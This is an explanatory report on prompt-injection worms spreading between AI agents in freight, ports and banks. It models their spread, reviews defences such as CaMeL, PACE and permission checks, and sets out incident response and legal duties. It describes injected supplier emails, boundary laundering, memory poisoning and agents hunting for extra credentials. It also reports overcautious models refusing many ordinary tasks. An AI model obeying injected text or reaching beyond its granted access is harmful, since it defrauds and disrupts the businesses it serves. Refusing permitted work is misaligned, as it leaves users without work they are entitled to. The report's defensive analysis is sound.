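Limits on what the agent may pay would stop few of these actions, because a thief doesn't need to change the price. Referring valuable loads to a person would help more, but only if the agent can reliably check what a load contains. If it relies on the packing list, the attacker can describe espresso machines as paper cups, and the load will look routine.

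A haulier's dispatcher might also accept a false address because the email seems to come from a familiar person at the broker. Replying to confirm the address wouldn't help, since the infected agent would answer. Besides relying on phone calls, the broker could set its booking system to stop agents from changing an address the customer has approved.

Stealing goods is harder to repeat on a large scale than stealing money, because each theft needs a lorry, a driver and somewhere to unload. An attacker who only wants to cause delay needs none of these. Suppose a terminal expects 3,000 lorries in a day, and infected agents cancel or move the appointments of 300. If a clerk needs ten minutes to sort out each appointment, the terminal has 50 hours of extra work, and the lorries queuing behind those 300 also have to wait.

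The response could cause further delay. A terminal that discovered a few false release codes might stop handing over containers until staff had checked all the codes. Refrigerated containers would need power in the meantime, and factories short of parts might have to stop production. Maersk reimbursed one customer about $1 million for chartering a jet to carry its stranded cargo during the NotPetya attack.

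### Two groups that seem safe separately

An infection that would die out among the brokers' agents alone, or among the hauliers' agents alone, could still grow across the two groups combined. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* shows how, using a model with two types of agent. One type can write messages and shared files, and the other is more isolated but uses some of what the first type produces. The same arithmetic applies if the two groups are brokers' agents and hauliers' agents. Matsuoka invented all the inputs, so the results illustrate the method and don't estimate any real risk.

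The model extends R0 to a matrix, B, with one row for each group that causes infections and one column for each group that catches them:

| | New infections among brokers' agents | New infections among hauliers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| One infected broker's agent | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| One infected haulier's agent | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

Each entry is an R0 for one route, such as from brokers to hauliers. If brokers' agents could infect only one another, 100 infections would lead to 75, then 56, then 42, and the outbreak would eventually end. It would end sooner among hauliers' agents.

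With infections passing between the groups, 100 infected brokers' agents infect 75 others at brokers and 40 at hauliers, or 115 in total. The next generation is

brokers: 75 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.55 ≈ 78

hauliers: 75 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.45 = 48

New infections have risen to 126 in this generation and reach 138 in the next. Growth settles at about 9 per cent per generation, so they double roughly every eight generations.

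The long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, also called its spectral radius, ρ. For two groups it is

ρ = [(a + d) + √((a + d)² − 4(ad − bc))] / 2

Here a + d is 1.20 and ad − bc is 0.3375 − 0.22 = 0.1175, so

ρ = [1.20 + √(1.44 − 0.47)] / 2 = 1.092

Like R0, ρ has a threshold of 1. If a and d are both below 1, ρ exceeds 1 when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). In the example, bc is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so ρ is above 1.

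One infected broker's agent illustrates the condition. Spread among brokers alone would bring the total to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 infected agents, including the first. Those four would infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 hauliers' agents, and spread among hauliers would raise that to about 2.9. The hauliers' agents would then infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 brokers' agents, so each outbreak among brokers would lead to an average of 1.6 more.

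An investigator who counted only infections at brokers would find 0.75 per infected broker's agent. Including those at hauliers would raise the figure to 1.15, but brokers and hauliers would have to share their findings, because a broker can't normally inspect a haulier's systems.

Matsuoka then supposes that the operators isolate messages, quarantine incoming files, prevent lasting changes to agents' instructions and remove infections faster. The first row of the matrix falls to 0.35 and 0.08, and the second to 0.10 and 0.12. This gives

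ρ = [0.47 + √0.0849] / 2 = 0.381

A hundred infected brokers' agents would now cause 43 infections in the next generation, then 17, then 6. These inputs are invented too, so the fall from 1.092 to 0.381 is not evidence of how well the controls work. The first example is also so close to the threshold that a much smaller change would bring ρ below 1. Reducing b from 0.40 to just below 0.25, for instance by filtering brokers' messages to hauliers, would be enough on its own.

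The matrix covers only infections that pass from agent to agent. Matsuoka treats a poisoned update that reaches many agents at once as a separate event, so the matrix would not predict an infection that arrives as NotPetya did, through an update to M.E.Doc. A poisoned update could infect thousands of agents even if ρ were 0.381, although each would then infect few others.

### What slows an infection down

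Freight companies use different software, so malicious text that works on one product may fail on another. C.H. Robinson builds its own agents, for example, while other brokers buy them from companies such as Chain. But Zha and Wang's worm moved between three agent frameworks without changes, and different products may run on models from the same few suppliers, as in banking.

The lack of direct links between companies' systems has been another barrier. Over about ten years, C.H. Robinson used digital forms and data exchange to automate only about 5 per cent of sea and air booking requests, mainly because its customers' many suppliers made the bookings. Agents get round this by reading whatever the suppliers send, which also makes it easier for an attacker to send them instructions. An agent that reads emails has to accept a paragraph of text that a form's container-number box could reject.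 The company expects its sea-freight booking agents to operate worldwide by early 2027, so this barrier is already weakening.

Sea voyages allow some time to correct mistakes. They typically take 15 to 35 days, according to C.H. Robinson, and a false delivery address may do no harm if somebody finds it before the ship arrives. There is much less time if a lorry is due to collect its load the next morning. The agents' messages travel just as fast in both cases, so slow ships limit the damage to goods but don't slow the infection.

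Paper and phone calls can keep some freight moving while staff clean the infected agents. A person who copies the container number and address by hand would leave out the injected text, though scanning the whole page for another agent to read might preserve it. Maersk's staff fell back on email accounts and WhatsApp in 2017, but these would be less reliable today because agents can read them too. Maersk also still had people who knew how to do the work manually, whereas a broker that has relied on agents for several years may not have enough staff to prepare quotes and bookings by hand.

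## Defences inside an AI service

To pass through an AI agent, an attack has to get the model to follow its text, stay in the agent's files or memory, and reach another agent. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* divides the reproduction number into factors that roughly match these steps:

R0 = contacts per day × days active × chance of delivery × chance that the text works × chance that the infection lasts

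Because the factors multiply, several weak defences can add up to a strong one. Halving three of the five factors would cut an R0 of 4 to 0.5. The formula has no factor for harmful actions, so blocking an agent's payments or commands doesn't by itself slow the spread. In the *AgentWorm* trials, agents that couldn't run commands still passed the attack on.

### Filters and model training

Most defences try to stop injected text from working when it first arrives. A filter is a program or a second model that looks for instructions in an email and removes them. Other tools mark or encode outside text so the model can tell where it came from. Developers also train models to ignore instructions from sources with little authority. All these methods depend on a model's judgement, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that they offer no formal guarantee.

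Some recent models resist standard attacks well. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents with no added defence, making 949 attack attempts on each model. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 may look safer than it is, because it also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

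Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got very different results on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues had adapted for teams. They reported the success rate of the most effective group of attacks on each model, not the average. Those attacks succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna, and DataSentinel, a detector of injected text, cut the rate only to 84 per cent. With Qwen3.8-27B, DataSentinel cut the rate from 48 to 35 per cent and didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, so a company can't judge its own agents by one published rate.

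Low attack success rates also tend to rise once attackers can adapt to a defence. In tests cited by Matsuoka, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve published defences tested.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) limits what an attack can do without relying on a model to recognise it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025, building on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the division. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program setting out the steps of the task. A quarantined model reads emails and documents, but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an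 amount. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. Injected text can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

A wrong value can still do harm, for example if it is the address the agent sends a file to. The interpreter therefore gives every value a label that records where it came from and who may read it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an email, and the address is still labelled untrusted when the program puts it in a new message. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules, which might forbid payments to any account number that came from an email.

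Other systems also track where data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes FIDES, which labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether outside text influenced the details of a sensitive action.

Labels can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program marks every invoice as routine by default and changes the mark only if the email contains the word "urgent". If the word is absent, the unchanged mark still depends on the email, but the interpreter may label it trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in the CaMeL software.

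In tests, giving each agent CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. But on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it also reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to plan without access to the data. If an invoice refers to a second document, an ordinary agent can find it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that.

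Agents that operate a computer through its screen need much longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for them and kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of larger commercial models. CaMeL is also slow, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a task may need several extra model calls.

Li and colleagues found much weaker protection. When they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time with Qwen, but 28 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. They were comparing CaMeL with their own design, and may have set CaMeL up less favourably. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for instance, had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance so that the privileged model could write a working program. The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from the set-up and how much from the choice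 of attacks.

### Standing instructions and memory

A company can prevent one kind of lasting infection by making an agent's standing instructions read-only. Matsuoka recommends keeping them in a separate system that the agent can't change, and checking them at the start of each session. The sandbox that stopped *AgentWorm* worked on the same principle. This is less convenient for the owner, who can no longer give the agent a new morning routine just by asking it to update its own file.

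Memory is harder to protect because an agent has to write to it. In one study cited by Matsuoka, researchers used poisoned documents to make assistants store false memories. This worked in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts on one model. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests.

Matsuoka recommends recording the source of each memory, keeping facts separate from procedures and deleting untrusted entries after a time. An agent should also need fresh permission before it acts on a memory. The manufacturer's payables agent could then keep a note that a supplier has changed banks, but the note alone wouldn't authorise a payment to the new account.

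Under the RTW-A defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, an agent can still use a file that contains outside text, through what Zha and Wang call an opaque read. Ordinary software opens the file and gives the model only a limited result, such as an error code. For example, a program could check the total on an invoice without showing the model any of the text.

None of these measures ensures that a stored fact is true. For example, a memory field that accepts only account numbers will still accept a thief's account number.

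### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving each system only the access that its task needs. To enforce it, a company can put a separate program between the model and its tools, with fixed rules about what to allow. The rules might limit payments to £5,000 and to suppliers already on file. Progent, one such program, gives developers a language for writing these rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) extended one of Progent's tests and found that attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time at first and 2.6 per cent after the attacker adapted. These results are preliminary and come from a sample of three, but they are much better than the results for filters.

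Li and colleagues designed PACE to work out an agent's permissions from the user's verified request and check every tool call just before it runs. Nothing the model writes can extend those permissions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the worst group of attacks never succeeded with Qwen, and succeeded 5 per cent of the time with DeepSeek and 8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as they did without PACE. An attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded on none of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 without it. With so few targets, the true success rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

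The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested relaxed some of the checks that their mathematical guarantee depends on. On a smaller set of tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn, PACE cut the share that agents completed from 67 to 33 per cent.

Strict checks can make an agent much less useful. Li and colleagues also tested MCIP Guardian, another safeguard on tool use. On a benchmark of poisoned tools, it cut the success rate of the worst attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna from 87 to 10 per cent, but the agent's refusal rate rose from 28 to 81 per cent.

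Credentials need limits too, because an attacker may be able to use a stolen key without going through the agent's checks. The attacker who altered Amazon's coding assistant used a token that gave more access than it should have. OpenAI's agents created tokens that let them propose changes to Hugging Face's code, then tried to use the company's automated build system to find more credentials. Hugging Face's rules on what that system could run blocked the attempt, according to Matsuoka.

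A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief the next day. But the company will keep issuing new tokens to an infected agent while it is still running. The agent can use them for anything they cover, so an infected payables agent could still pay the wrong supplier.

### Limits on outgoing messages

The invoice scenario assumed that an infected payables agent wrote to 200 suppliers and infected 2 per cent of them, giving an R0 of 4. If the agent could send free text to only 40 suppliers before somebody checked it, R0 would fall to 0.8. It could still send all 200 payment notices as fixed forms, with the order number, amount and date taken from the manufacturer's own records. Suppliers with unusual questions might have to wait for a person to reply.

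Restricting outgoing data also helps protect secrets. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outsider's email could make the assistant look up confidential information and include it in a web request that the attacker could see. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Matsuoka recommends that no agent should have both broad access to secrets and an unrestricted way to send data out. Even with a list of permitted channels, an agent allowed to send email can leak data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

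An attack can spread through messages between agents even when each agent has its own protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on the chat service Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the injected text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated that text as part of its user's request and added the email to its plan.

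The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. They argue that almost any team of CaMeL agents that handles untrusted data has this weakness, because some ordinary request will make one agent include that data in its instructions to another.

The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and the agents' completion rate on maintenance tasks was only 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

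Multi-CaMeL works only when each agent takes instructions from a single agent above it. It doesn't yet cover agents that write to one another as equals or share files, as agents at different companies would. A manufacturer and its bank would also have to adopt the same message format.

### A harmful supplier email, step by step

In this illustrative example, the food manufacturer rebuilds its payables agent with these defences. The infected packaging company then emails the manufacturer a real invoice for £4,800, but with the account number changed and a self-copying prompt added.

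1. **Planning.** Before any model reads the email, the privileged model writes the program. It will extract the order number, amount and account number, compare them with the manufacturer's records, pay if they match and send a notice.
2. **Reading.** The quarantined model reads the email and, in the worst case, follows the injected text. It has no tools and can return only the three values. The interpreter rejects any value in the wrong format and labels the rest as coming from the email.
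3. **Payment.** The account number doesn't match the one on file, so the program holds the payment and asks a clerk to check it. The clerk phones the packaging company on a number already in the records. Even if the program had tried to pay the new account, the agent's credentials cover only approved accounts.
4. **Storage.** The agent records the order number and the result, but none of the email's text. It can't change its standing instructions.
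5. **Reply.** The packaging company receives a fixed form saying that payment is on hold. The injected text doesn't go to any other supplier.

The attacker can still influence which of the program's existing steps the agent takes, a weakness researchers call branch steering. An attacker could change the account number on hundreds of invoices so that they all go to the clerk, who might start approving them without phoning. The clerk could also restart the infection by pasting the email into an ordinary AI assistant and asking what to do.

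### Signatures and agent identity

A digital signature on a skill or software package shows who published it and whether anybody has altered it since. This can expose publishers who imitate well-known brands. One such publisher was behind more than half of the confirmed malicious skills. Signatures also help against developers who show customers a harmless tool description, then change it after the customers have approved the tool. Matsuoka recommends recording a hash of each approved model, skill and tool description, and asking for new approval whenever the hash changes.

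A signature doesn't show that software is safe. The tampered updates to Amazon Q and M.E.Doc both came through official channels, so companies that sign software must also protect the system that builds it.

Reviewing a skill before signing it has limits too. Li and colleagues describe two email skills with identical code but different written instructions. One tells the model to use a fixed template, and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. Reading the instructions may help, but an attacker can word them so the danger isn't obvious. Li and colleagues prove that if a review gives a safe skill and a leaking one the same result, that review can't justify removing the checks on what the skill does when it runs.

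Agents can also sign their messages to prove who sent them. This stops an outsider from posing as a supplier's agent and helps investigators trace an infection and block its source. But an infected agent still has its signing key, and its framework will sign a self-copying prompt just as it signs an invoice. The packaging company's email would pass every check of the sender's identity. In Zha and Wang's tests, the worm reached a more powerful agent because that agent trusted messages from its peers.

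The manufacturer should therefore use the sender's identity to decide which requests to consider, but still treat the message's text as untrusted. For example, a verified supplier may ask about its own invoices but shouldn't be able to change another supplier's bank details or the agent's instructions.

### Using different models

Running agents on several models can slow an attack that works on only one of them. Suppose each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and the attack succeeds 84 per cent of the time, as *AgentWorm* did against Minimax-M2.5. If every agent uses that model, each infected agent causes 4.2 new infections per cycle. If half use an immune model, the number falls to 2.1. If the agents are split equally among five models and only one is vulnerable, it falls to 0.84.

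But attacks often work on more than one model. *AgentWorm* also succeeded 40 per cent of the time against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in its tests. In an even mix of Minimax and Kimi agents, each infected agent would cause about 3.1 new infections per cycle, assuming the attack crosses between models as easily as it spreads within one. Using Kimi alone would cut that to 2.0, so choosing a more resistant model would help more than mixing the two. The same version of Zha and Wang's worm infected agents running on an OpenAI model and agents running on a Google model.

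If two agents handle an invoice in turn and either can make payments, an attacker needs to deceive only the weaker one. If one agent proposes a payment and another must approve it, the attacker has to deceive both, which should be harder when they use different models. The approving agent must not rely only on the first agent's summary, because the attack may have altered it. But if it reads the original email, the injected text may affect it too.

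Every extra model also brings another supplier, another set of access keys and more updates to test. A small company might be safer with one model and strict limits on what its agents can do.

### Matsuoka's cut sets

Matsuoka's "Order 66" scenario requires the six conditions listed earlier, from the planting of a hidden rule to the failure of recovery, and at least one of three routes for reaching many agents. A cut set is a group of events that, if prevented, would close all three routes. It is minimal if leaving out any one event would leave a route open.

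| Event that defenders prevent | Route 1: a popular model or skill | Route 2: shared memory | Route 3: agent to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of a poisoned model or skill | Closed | Open | Open |
| Planting of a rule in shared memory | Open | Closed | Open |
| Broadcast of the trigger | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Spread between agents | Open | Open | Closed |
| Any one of the six conditions | Closed | Closed | Closed |

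Every route needs all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would block every route, which makes each condition a minimal cut set by itself. If defenders can't reliably prevent any of the six, they have to block the three routes. The first two routes both need a broadcast trigger, so blocking broadcasts and preventing spread between agents, which is the third route, forms a cut set of two. Defenders can instead block each route separately, with a cut set of three that consists of blocking poisoned models and skills, the planting of rules in shared memory, and spread between agents.

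A company that scans every model and skill but lets agents write freely to shared memory has blocked only one route of attack. Even if it filtered messages for triggers, an attack could still spread from one agent to another.

Some of the six conditions are much easier to prevent than others. Defenders can't be sure of finding every hidden rule or recognising every trigger, but they can put permission checks outside the model and keep important files where the agent can't access them. Protected backups can limit the total damage, though they can't prevent the first deletion.

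A permission check can fully block an attack's spread through an agent only if it covers every way the agent can act. OpenClaw's restriction on commands was incomplete because it left out the file-editing tool. In Matsuoka's example, a well-defended company blocks each attack route in at least two places, so one such mistake wouldn't leave a route open.

The cut sets are also designed to prevent mass destruction, which is a narrower aim than stopping an infection. A check that blocks every harmful deletion is a minimal cut set, but infected agents could still pass the attack on. If one of them later reached a company without the check, it could infect an agent there that can delete files.

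## Containing an outbreak in banks, ports and other critical infrastructure

Some infections will get past the defences inside an AI service. The operator then has to stop the spread without stopping payments or cargo that other people depend on.

An outbreak among AI agents calls for the steps in official plans for conventional cyberattacks, plus some new ones. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators of essential services to assume that attackers already have some access to their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, operators should be able to disconnect this equipment from suppliers and business networks and still serve priority customers for "weeks to months". They should also practise replacing compromised systems and working manually.

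### An illustrative outbreak at a container terminal

In this hypothetical example, a container terminal has three AI agents. A booking agent exchanges emails with hauliers, a yard agent turns bookings into work orders for the cranes, and an accounts agent pays suppliers. All three share a document store. A haulier's infected agent sends the booking agent a self-copying prompt.

Terminal staff detect the infection when the booking agent writes to a fake haulier they had put in the address book as a decoy. No legitimate booking would involve it. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's cybersecurity agency recommends similar traps against automated attackers, because such attackers currently prioritise speed over stealth. A sudden rise in model use can also signal an infection. The terminal keeps its logs on a separate system, since an infected agent might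 be able to delete its own.

Staff immediately stop all three agents from sending messages or writing to the shared store, including the two that seem healthy. They then copy the agents' memories and files as evidence. Somebody on duty must have the authority to do this at night. A CISA alert of 30 November advises organisations to name such people in advance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Staff also warn the terminal's hauliers, because infected messages may already be in their mailboxes. They do this by phone because an email quoting the injected text could infect the hauliers' agents.

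Next, staff disable the agents' accounts and then cancel their access keys, because in the opposite order the login system might issue new keys to an agent that was still running. They also cancel any other password the agents could have read. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic that found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. That figure comes from conventional attacks, but an injected agent could leak a password just as quickly.

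The terminal now has to work manually. If 3,000 lorries are due each day and each booking takes ten minutes to check, 20 clerks working eight hours each can clear only 960. The terminal so needs a list of cargo to clear first, such as medicines and refrigerated food, and enough people who still know how to do the work by hand.

### Rebuilding from trusted copies

Installing a clean model isn't enough to clean an infected agent, because the model will read the agent's old instructions, notes and documents as soon as it starts, and any of them could reinfect it. Staff also have to restore each of these from a copy they trust.

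| What to restore | How it could reinfect a clean model | Trusted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The framework loads them at every session | An approved version that agents can't edit |
| Memory | The framework gives old notes to the model | A backup from before the first infected message, or an empty memory |
| Documents and mailboxes | The agent retrieves an infected email while looking for a related one | Records that staff have checked without using an agent |
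| Skills and tools | The agent opens a skill that contains the injected text | Approved versions with matching hashes |
| Settings and scheduled tasks | A startup command runs the attack again | A list of approved settings |

Finding out when the infection began may be the hardest part. If the booking agent received the prompt nine days ago and the terminal keeps daily backups for only a week, every backup could contain it. An older copy would be clean but would lack the latest bookings. The terminal should recover those from its booking database, because having the agent reread its email would deliver the attack again. Maersk recovered because one server happened to be offline, but an operator can keep an offline copy deliberately.

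The three agents also need to stay disconnected from each other until all of them are clean. If staff restore the booking agent and reconnect it to a yard agent that is still infected, the yard agent may reinfect it, and staff would have to restore it again.

The terminal then reconnects to other companies in stages. It begins with fixed forms without free-text fields, and later lets the booking agent write to a few hauliers that have cleaned their own agents. Limiting contacts at first should keep R0 below 1 even if the clean-up missed something.

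### Agents with accounts on both sides

Network segmentation means dividing a network into zones and allowing only specified traffic between them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by agencies from seven countries, uses a common model that sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. Sensors and motors are at level 0, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. Language models usually work at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the equipment below. If data can only flow up from the equipment to the business network, an infected agent in the business network cannot send an order to a crane.

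The terminal's yard agent defeats this arrangement because it has an account on each side. It reads bookings in the business network and writes work orders in the network that runs the cranes. The firewall lets it through because its login is valid. The attacker doesn't need to break into the crane network, since the agent carries the injected text across in its normal work.

The terminal could solve this by dividing the job between an agent and an ordinary program. The agent, on the business side, would propose a container number, position and time. The program, on the other side, would accept only those three values and check them against the yard's records. An attacker might still get the wrong container moved, but the injected text would stay in the business network.

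An April guide from American agencies gives further advice on segmentation, covering zones, the connections between them and access control, as Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*. A National Security Agency information sheet advises operators to assume that an intruder is already inside and to keep verifying users, devices and communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The yard agent would pass an identity check, so the operator also has to check its requests.

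Disconnecting a zone may also disable its AI. If the yard agent uses a model on a supplier's servers, it will stop working as soon as the terminal isolates the crane network. Guidance from CISA and four allied agencies advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual methods ready for such cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. The guidance also recommends reserving some AI capacity for incident response. Otherwise infected agents could use up the company's quota when its security staff need it.

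### When to shut down automatically

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". If infections doubled every ten minutes, one infected agent would become 64 in that hour. An automatic shutdown could take the system offline at once, but false alarms would also trigger it.

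Acting automatically is worthwhile if

P × L > C

where P is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the extra damage that an hour's delay would allow, and C is the cost of stopping for that hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that closing the terminal's gate costs £60,000 an hour and that delay in a real outbreak adds £2 million of damage. Automatic closure makes sense if at least 3 per cent of alarms are real. If pausing the agents' free-text messages costs £2,000 an hour and prevents the same damage, one real alarm in 1,000 is enough.

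The best steps to automate are those that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A bank could automatically pause its AI agents' messages and hold payments that an agent had proposed, while salaries, card payments and standing orders continued through its ordinary systems. A person would decide whether to stop all payments, because doing so could leave other banks short of money they expected that day, or set off a bank run.

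Attackers could also exploit a shutdown that is too easy to trigger. Someone who wanted to close a port would only need to send its agents enough suspicious text to set off the alarm. The operator can reduce this risk by first isolating the agent that received the text, then shutting down more only if other agents start behaving the same way.

### How botnets were reduced

Internet providers can cut off infected customers, as they did with Mirai. Coverage of Anthropic's experiments on household devices mentioned a clean-up rate of 92 per cent in 14 days, a figure that comes from a trial at one European provider. In that trial, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues randomly divided 123 infected customers into three groups (*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, 2019).

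| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email with instructions | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved websites until they reported how they had fixed the problem, asked the provider for help or had waited 30 days. They cleaned their devices faster than customers who received no notice, by a statistically significant margin, but notifying customers by email had no measurable effect.

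Most infections would have disappeared without quarantine. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so many owners probably cleaned theirs by switching them off. The 74 per cent rate without any notice is equivalent to infections halving about every week, and quarantine shortened that to about four days.

The provider also missed many infections because it relied on an outside list that typically included only about a tenth of the infected addresses visible to a larger network of sensors. Çetin and colleagues add that providers have little incentive to quarantine customers on a larger scale.

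Reinfection was rare among quarantined customers. In an earlier group of 97, only five had another infection during a later five-month period. In the laboratory, however, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up trial with 177 customers, found that 92 per cent of notified customers took at least one of five recommended steps. Only 24 per cent took all five, which increased the chance of a successful clean-up by 32 per cent. Other malware in the home reduced that chance by 54 per cent.

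Without help, an outbreak among AI agents would probably clear up more slowly than Mirai did, because agents keep their memories after a restart and companies rarely switch them off. Even Mirai lasted longer on the internet provider's business network, where only 58 per cent of customers were clean after 14 days. But a company should know which agents it runs, whereas the provider couldn't tell customers which of their devices was infected. An email service could use a quarantine like the provider's, holding messages from infected agents and telling their owners why.

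Police can also seize a botnet's control servers. In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers. They used its update system to distribute a program that removed the malware in April. Criminals had begun rebuilding Emotet by November.

### What fails without a command channel

Seizing servers, blocking their addresses and sending a removal order all depend on a command channel. A self-copying prompt can spread without one, so cutting off an attacker's orders doesn't stop infected agents from infecting others.

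Some botnets, such as GameOver Zeus, have no central server, and the infected computers pass orders to one another. In 2014 the authorities and security researchers disrupted the botnet by giving these computers false lists of neighbours, which led them to machines that investigators controlled. Infected AI agents would be harder to redirect because they use their owners' ordinary contacts. Investigators could send the agents a message telling them to delete the injected text, but that would be another prompt injection, with unpredictable effects on other companies' systems.

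A worm that carries its own model raises a similar problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the kind of worm Anthropic studied would have no central off switch. If it saved its model to a device's permanent storage, it might also survive the restarts that removed Mirai. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois pointed out that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are the greater danger at present.

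The remaining methods work on one system or connection at a time. Owners can clean their agents, message services can hold infected text, developers can repair frameworks, and Internet providers can isolate devices. None of these requires finding the attacker, but to contain the outbreak, together they have to remove infections faster than new ones appear.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity cover infection between AI agents if its effects are serious enough, though neither mentions it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) addresses it more directly, in a section on "structural risks". InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), a Greek report, describes these as failures that spread from linked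 agents through an organisation's systems. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance, none of them legally binding.

| Rule or guidance | Who is bound | Main requirements | Does it cover infection between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Most EU financial firms, with direct oversight of their critical technology suppliers | Report a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it; test systems and plan for recovery | Yes, if the incident is major |
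| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and food | Give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72; manage supplier risks and backups | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| US bank notification rule | Federally supervised banks and their service providers | Banks tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred | Yes, if it seriously disrupts the bank or is likely to |
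| US securities rules | Listed companies | Disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | Only if it matters to investors |
| US critical infrastructure reporting act (CIRCIA) | Nobody yet | Would require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Depends on the final rule |
| CISA guidance on AI in industrial systems | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Understand and test the AI, supervise it and provide failsafes | Lists prompt injection as a risk and "cascading compromise" as a possible result |
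| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners' guidance on agents | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Limit permissions, use short-lived credentials and require human approval for high-impact actions | Closely, under structural risks |

It can be hard to tell whether an infected agent must be reported before it has done any harm. If a bank's service agent passes on injected text but loses no money or data, the incident may not count as major under DORA, although the bank could report the threat voluntarily. NIS2, however, counts an incident as significant even if it is only "capable of" causing considerable damage to others. A port whose agent had sent a self-copying prompt to 200 hauliers might therefore have to report it before any damage occurred.

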